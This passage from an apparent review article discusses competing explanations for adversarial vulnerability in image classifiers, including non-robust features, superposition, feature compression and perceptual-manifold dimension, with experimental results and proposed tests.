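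Reznik and colleagues also used a generative model to make images on which two robust networks disagreed, then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each choice could match only one of the two networks, so the average agreement with people had to be about 50%. A design closer to human vision should have scored well above that, but all four networks, two convolutional and two transformers, scored between 48.6% and 51.3%.

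Adding convolution can make a transformer more robust. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) replaced the layer that cuts the image into patches with a convolutional one in both ViT and ConvNeXt. After adversarial training, both models resisted L∞ attacks better, and their resistance to L1 and L2 attacks, which were not used in training, improved even more. This would be hard to explain if convolution were a main source of the vulnerability.

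## Explanations that do not start from the data manifold

If convolution is not the main source of the vulnerability, the cause may be something all image classifiers share, such as the patterns they learn or how they store them. Several explanations start from this possibility, and they overlap with the geometric explanations more than you would expect from their titles.

### Features that predict the label but are easy to reverse

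Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that attacks work by changing patterns that really do predict the label. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero. It is robust if the average stays above zero after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to every image:

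average of [ min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0.

*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) calls this average the feature's robust usefulness. Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, robust or not. Learning a non-robust feature makes a network more accurate, but it also lets an attacker reverse that feature with a tiny change to the input.

To test whether photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues took each CIFAR-10 training image, chose a wrong class for it, and used PGD with an L2 budget of 0.5 to make an ordinary network assign that class. They then labelled the altered image with that class. To a person, the new training set looks like mislabelled photographs. They trained a new network on it in the ordinary way and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled images. They did the same with Restricted ImageNet, which groups ImageNet photographs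 into nine broad classes, using an L2 budget of 3.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, wrong class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, wrong class always the next in the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the strongest evidence. In that training set, every picture that looks like a cat is labeled as the next class, so a network that learned what cats look like would get test images of cats wrong. The correct answers must have come from the perturbations. When the CIFAR-10 perturbations were made with an adversarially trained network instead, accuracy fell to 25.2% for random classes and 5.8% for the next class, so the procedure does not always produce accurate networks.

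In a companion experiment, the researchers tried to remove the fragile features. For each training image, they altered an unrelated image until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network responded to both in nearly the same way, then gave the altered image the training image's label. A network trained in the ordinary way on these altered images classified 85.4% of clean test images correctly and 48.2% under attack at an L2 budget of 0.25. Under the same attack, accuracy was 4.5% after ordinary training on the original images and 82.5% after adversarial training.

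### Objections to the experiment

*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, a published comment on the paper, attributes the result to distillation, in which one network learns to copy another from its outputs. Ilyas and colleagues replied that the result also holds when the two networks have different designs, so the second cannot be copying the first one's weights. It could still be copying the first network's features, but they say this is their hypothesis, because copying useless features would not produce an accurate classifier.

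Some adversarial examples contain nothing useful. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed examples that exploit flaws in one classifier rather than properties of the data, and designed them not to transfer to other networks. A network trained on them did not learn to classify normal images. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist. They link transfer to fragile features that different networks share, and found that the network designs that learned best from images altered using a ResNet-50 were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples.

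Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, question how useful the fragile features are. They built one set of images from an ordinary network's features and another from a robust network's, then trained new networks on each set. Some networks learned from labels and others without them, for example by filling in missing patches or removing noise. A simple classifier then used what each network had learned. On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, learning from labels with the fragile features reached 64.5% of the accuracy achieved with natural images. A diffusion model reached only 14.1%, and contrastive learning, which matches different versions of the same image, 7.4%. With the robust features, all three figures were above 77%.

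Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that fragile features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning. But a faint pattern accounts for little of an image's content, so training a network to restore images does little to make it learn the pattern, even if the pattern predicts the label perfectly. The result therefore doesn't show that the patterns are accidental. Li, Wang and colleagues also found that networks trained on the supposedly robust images had little robustness under AutoAttack in L∞. That weakens the companion experiment, although the original network had been trained against L2 attacks.

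### Why the features may lie in low-variance directions

The relabelled images count against the idea that perturbations are meaningless noise off the data manifold. If the manifold is flat, all test photographs have the same value along any direction in which natural images never vary. A network that relied only on such directions would assign every photograph the same class. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that also occur in natural images.

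The patterns may be very faint, however, and this would reconcile the experiment with much of the geometric evidence. Ilyas and colleagues analyse two classes that follow normal distributions with opposite means, μ and −μ, and the same covariance matrix Σ. The most accurate classifier is

sign(xᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ).

If the directions vary independently, the weight on each one is its mean divided by its variance, so faint directions can get very large weights. Suppose the classes have means of ±1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 in one direction, and means of ±0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05 in another. The two directions separate the classes equally well.

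| Classifier | Weights | Error rate | Distance from a class mean to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the first direction | 4, 0 | 2.3% | 1.00 |
| Uses both directions | 4, 40 | 0.2% | 0.20 |

The second classifier makes about a tenth as many errors as the first, but its boundary is a fifth as far away, and 99% of the squared length of the shortest attack lies in the faint direction. The geometry is the same as in boundary tilting, but Tanay and Griffin blamed overfitting for the tilt, while here the tilt improves accuracy on new images. This geometry also fits the finding that ordinary networks' gradients point mostly away from the directions in which images vary most.

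In this model, adversarial training acts roughly as if every direction had extra variance, which matters most where the real variance is small. If both directions in the example had an extra variance of 0.25, the weights would become 2 and 0.4, the boundary would move back to a distance of about 1, and the error rate would rise to 2.1%. Robust networks may therefore lose accuracy because they give up faint but real signals.

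### Superposition

A layer with N units has at most N mutually orthogonal directions. If it represents more than N features, some of their directions must overlap, so activating one feature slightly activates others. This arrangement is called superposition. It does little harm on normal images if only a few features are active at a time, but an attacker can activate many overlapping features at once. Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples.

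To estimate the effect in one layer, suppose k features have directions of length 1, spread evenly through N dimensions, one per unit. The squared overlaps of one direction with all k directions, including itself, add up to k/N. An attacker who changes every feature in proportion to its overlap with a target feature moves the target's reading √(k/N) times as far as a change of the same length to the target alone. With 100 features in 20 units, the factor is √5, or about 2.2, and four-fifths of the squared length of the change is in features unrelated to the target. This could explain why perturbations look like noise. But a tenfold effect would require 100 features per unit, so superposition in a single layer explains only part of the vulnerability. Gorton and Lewis argue that the errors accumulate from layer to layer.

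One test of the idea used small networks that squeeze 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. The rarer the features are, the more of them a network packs in. Across 30 networks, those with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and under one type of attack the correlation was about 0.99. Adversarial training reduced superposition, and in one comparison it halved the average overlap between features. However, vulnerability dropped when features paired up at opposite ends of the same axis, so the arrangement of features matters as well as their number.

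Nobody can yet control superposition directly in a full-sized network, so the evidence from ResNet18 is indirect. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on versions of the network with different amounts of adversarial training. These autoencoders approximate a layer's activity using a few features at a time. The activity of the more robust versions was easier to reconstruct, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. However, if adversarial training makes a network drop fragile features, there would be fewer features to reconstruct whether or not their overlap had caused the vulnerability.

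They also found that PGD examples activated 351 features on average in the last stage, compared with 126 for clean images and 128 for FGSM examples. The high PGD count fits the theory, but an autoencoder trained on normal activity may need more features to describe any unfamiliar activity.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, make the more modest claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary. They trained linear networks that pass their input through a narrow layer, so that the directions for different classes must overlap. The best L2 attack from class j to class k is proportional to

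Wᵀ(w_k − w_j),

where W holds the weights into the narrow layer and w_j and w_k are the directions from which the network reads the two classes. The perturbations that PGD found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction. But the formula is simply the gradient of a linear network, which PGD would follow with or without superposition.

Their result on transfer is more informative. The share of attacks that transferred between networks rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' arrangements of features became more alike. If networks trained on similar data arrange their features similarly, this would help explain why they share adversarial directions.

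Superposition is common in real classifiers. A ResNet-18 for ImageNet, for example, computes 1,000 class scores from 512 dimensions. But superposition is not necessary for a classifier to be easy to fool, because a linear classifier with two classes is easy to fool and needs only one direction. Superposition is also compatible with the idea of fragile features. Gorton and Lewis explain the relabelled images by suggesting that perturbations contain overlapping combinations of useful features, from which a new network can learn.

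### Compression of features

*Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2024) compares a network with the best possible classifier, while most explanations compare an attack with random noise. Gao and colleagues think a network uses only a few of the many directions that separate the classes, so an attacker has to change only those few.

Their simplest example has n random points in an n-dimensional space, each in its own class. The points are about √(2n) apart, so a classifier that picks the nearest point can withstand any change up to half that length, which is about 39 when n is 3,072. A linear network can also separate the classes by giving each one a score of 1 at its own point and 0 at all the others. Each score then depends only on the part of the input that is perpendicular to all the other classes' points. For the class's own point,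 that part typically has a length of about 1, however large n is, and a change of similar size fools the network. The network is therefore only about 1/√n as robust as the nearest-point classifier.

Gao and colleagues measure compression by the cosine of the angle between the network's gradient and the line to the nearest example of another class. If the gradient's length stays about the same, this cosine is the network's robustness as a fraction of the best possible. In Tanay and Griffin's two-point example, the cosine equals 1/√(1 + t²), which is also the distance to their tilted boundary. Compression and boundary tilting are therefore the same thing for a linear classifier. But compression can also occur when the data span the whole space, as the random points do.

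The theory worked well on small linear networks with 12 inputs, where it predicted an average ratio of 0.33 and the trained networks had 0.36. It worked less well on images. For four pairs of ImageNet photographs, each with an English springer and an Afghan hound, the length of a successful attack was 6% to 8% of half the distance between the photographs. The cosines were mostly below 0.01, far too small to explain this by themselves, and the predictions of 3% to 8% also depend on how the gradient's length changes between the two photographs. Half the distance between the photographs is also a poor estimate of the perturbation an ideal classifier could withstand, since two photographs of dogs differ in pose and background as well as breed.

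Gao and colleagues reject the explanation based on fragile features. They argue that a fragile feature may be a fragment of a robust one, and that removing it from the data could make a robust classifier harder to build. In their example with n points, the fragment is what remains of each point, and the network would be more robust if it also used the rest of the point.

### Perceptual manifolds and exponential misalignment

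Salvatore and colleagues define a network's perceptual manifold for a class, such as cat, as the set of all inputs to which the network gives that class a probability above 0.9, including inputs that resemble no photograph. To sample this set, they start from random noise and follow the gradient that raises the probability, keeping all pixel values between 0 and 1, until the probability exceeds 0.9.

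They estimate the dimension of these samples in two ways. The first is the formula for D that Jiang and colleagues applied to hidden layers, which counts the directions with substantial variance. The second uses the ratio of the distances from each sample to its second-nearest and nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, the chance that this ratio exceeds r is r^(−d), so half the ratios are above 1.07 when d is 10, but above only 1.0014 when d is 500. The number of samples needed grows exponentially with the dimension, so this estimate is a lower limit for large regions.

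| Network and data | Ambient dimension | D for natural images of a class | D for the perceptual manifold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 10 | about 3,060 |
| Most robust networks tested, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 10 | about 250 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | about 20 | over 130,000 |
| CLIP, photographs of scenes | 150,528 | about 20 | over 135,000 |

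CLIP, which matches images with text, had as large a region for a string of meaningless letters as for "a photo of a bedroom". Because volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, Salvatore and colleagues call the mismatch between networks and people "exponential misalignment". Among 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the more robust generally had lower-dimensional regions. Samples from most regions looked like static, but a few from the most robust networks, in classes with a dimension of roughly 80 to 300, looked like horses, dogs or deer.

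They explain adversarial examples by distance. If a region is an ellipsoid of d dimensions at a random place in the space, the average squared distance to it from a random point is about

(n − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the ellipsoid's effective radius. With n = 3,072, the first term is 509 for d = 20 but only 2 for d = 3,060. A region that extends in almost every direction therefore comes close to any image. Since natural images vary in few directions, most of the nearby errors lie off the data manifold, but the account allows errors on it too. It does not require the network to have learned anything false about natural images.

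The formula explains the trend better than it explains the size of real attacks. In the toy model, the squared distance falls from about 500 to about 50, which is still a distance of about 7, whereas attacks on ordinary CIFAR-10 networks often need a distance of only 0.1 to 0.3. The "dimension" estimates describe how evenly the region above the threshold is spread out, rather than its literal dimension. If a network's output is continuous, every nonempty region of this kind has all n dimensions, whether or not the network is robust.

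The sampling method may also produce part of the link between dimension and robustness. Random static varies in nearly all 3,072 directions. If a network is easy to fool, the search ends close to where it started, so the samples keep the static's high dimension. Consistent with this, the measured distances shrink towards zero for the networks with the highest dimensions. Ordinary networks confidently assign classes to inputs very close to almost any static, but high dimension may be another way to describe that fact rather than its cause.

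Salvatore and colleagues also argue that fragile features can't be the whole explanation, because robust networks have more compact regions overall and don't just ignore certain features. But ignoring thousands of faint directions could make a region more compact, so the two accounts are compatible.

### Observations that would separate these accounts

One could separate fragile features from meaningless off-manifold errors by repeating the relabelled-image experiment with perturbations confined to directions in which natural images never vary. Grey borders around MNIST digits provide exactly these directions. If attacks on the border fool a network, but a new network trained on them learns nothing about normal digits, then some adversarial examples do not need useful features. The share of ordinary attacks that still work without the border would show how much this weakness matters.

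The superposition explanation predicts that a network becomes more robust when its layers have more room for the same features. If wider networks learned the same features with less overlap and were no harder to fool, overlap would not be the main cause. This is hard to test because a wider network may also learn more features.

The effect of longer training could also distinguish some of the accounts. In the model with two normal distributions, a classifier becomes more accurate and less robust as it gives faint directions their full weight. Haldar and colleagues expect longer training to make networks more robust, but they tested this only with PGD. Repeating their long runs with AutoAttack would test it directly.

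Researchers could test exponential misalignment by training a network to put random static in an extra class, "none of these". This should shrink the regions of its other classes far from any photograph. If attacks on photographs then needed changes no larger than before, the size of those regions could not be what makes ordinary images vulnerable. If the attacks needed larger changes, that would support the explanation directly, whereas the existing comparison between networks shows only a correlation.
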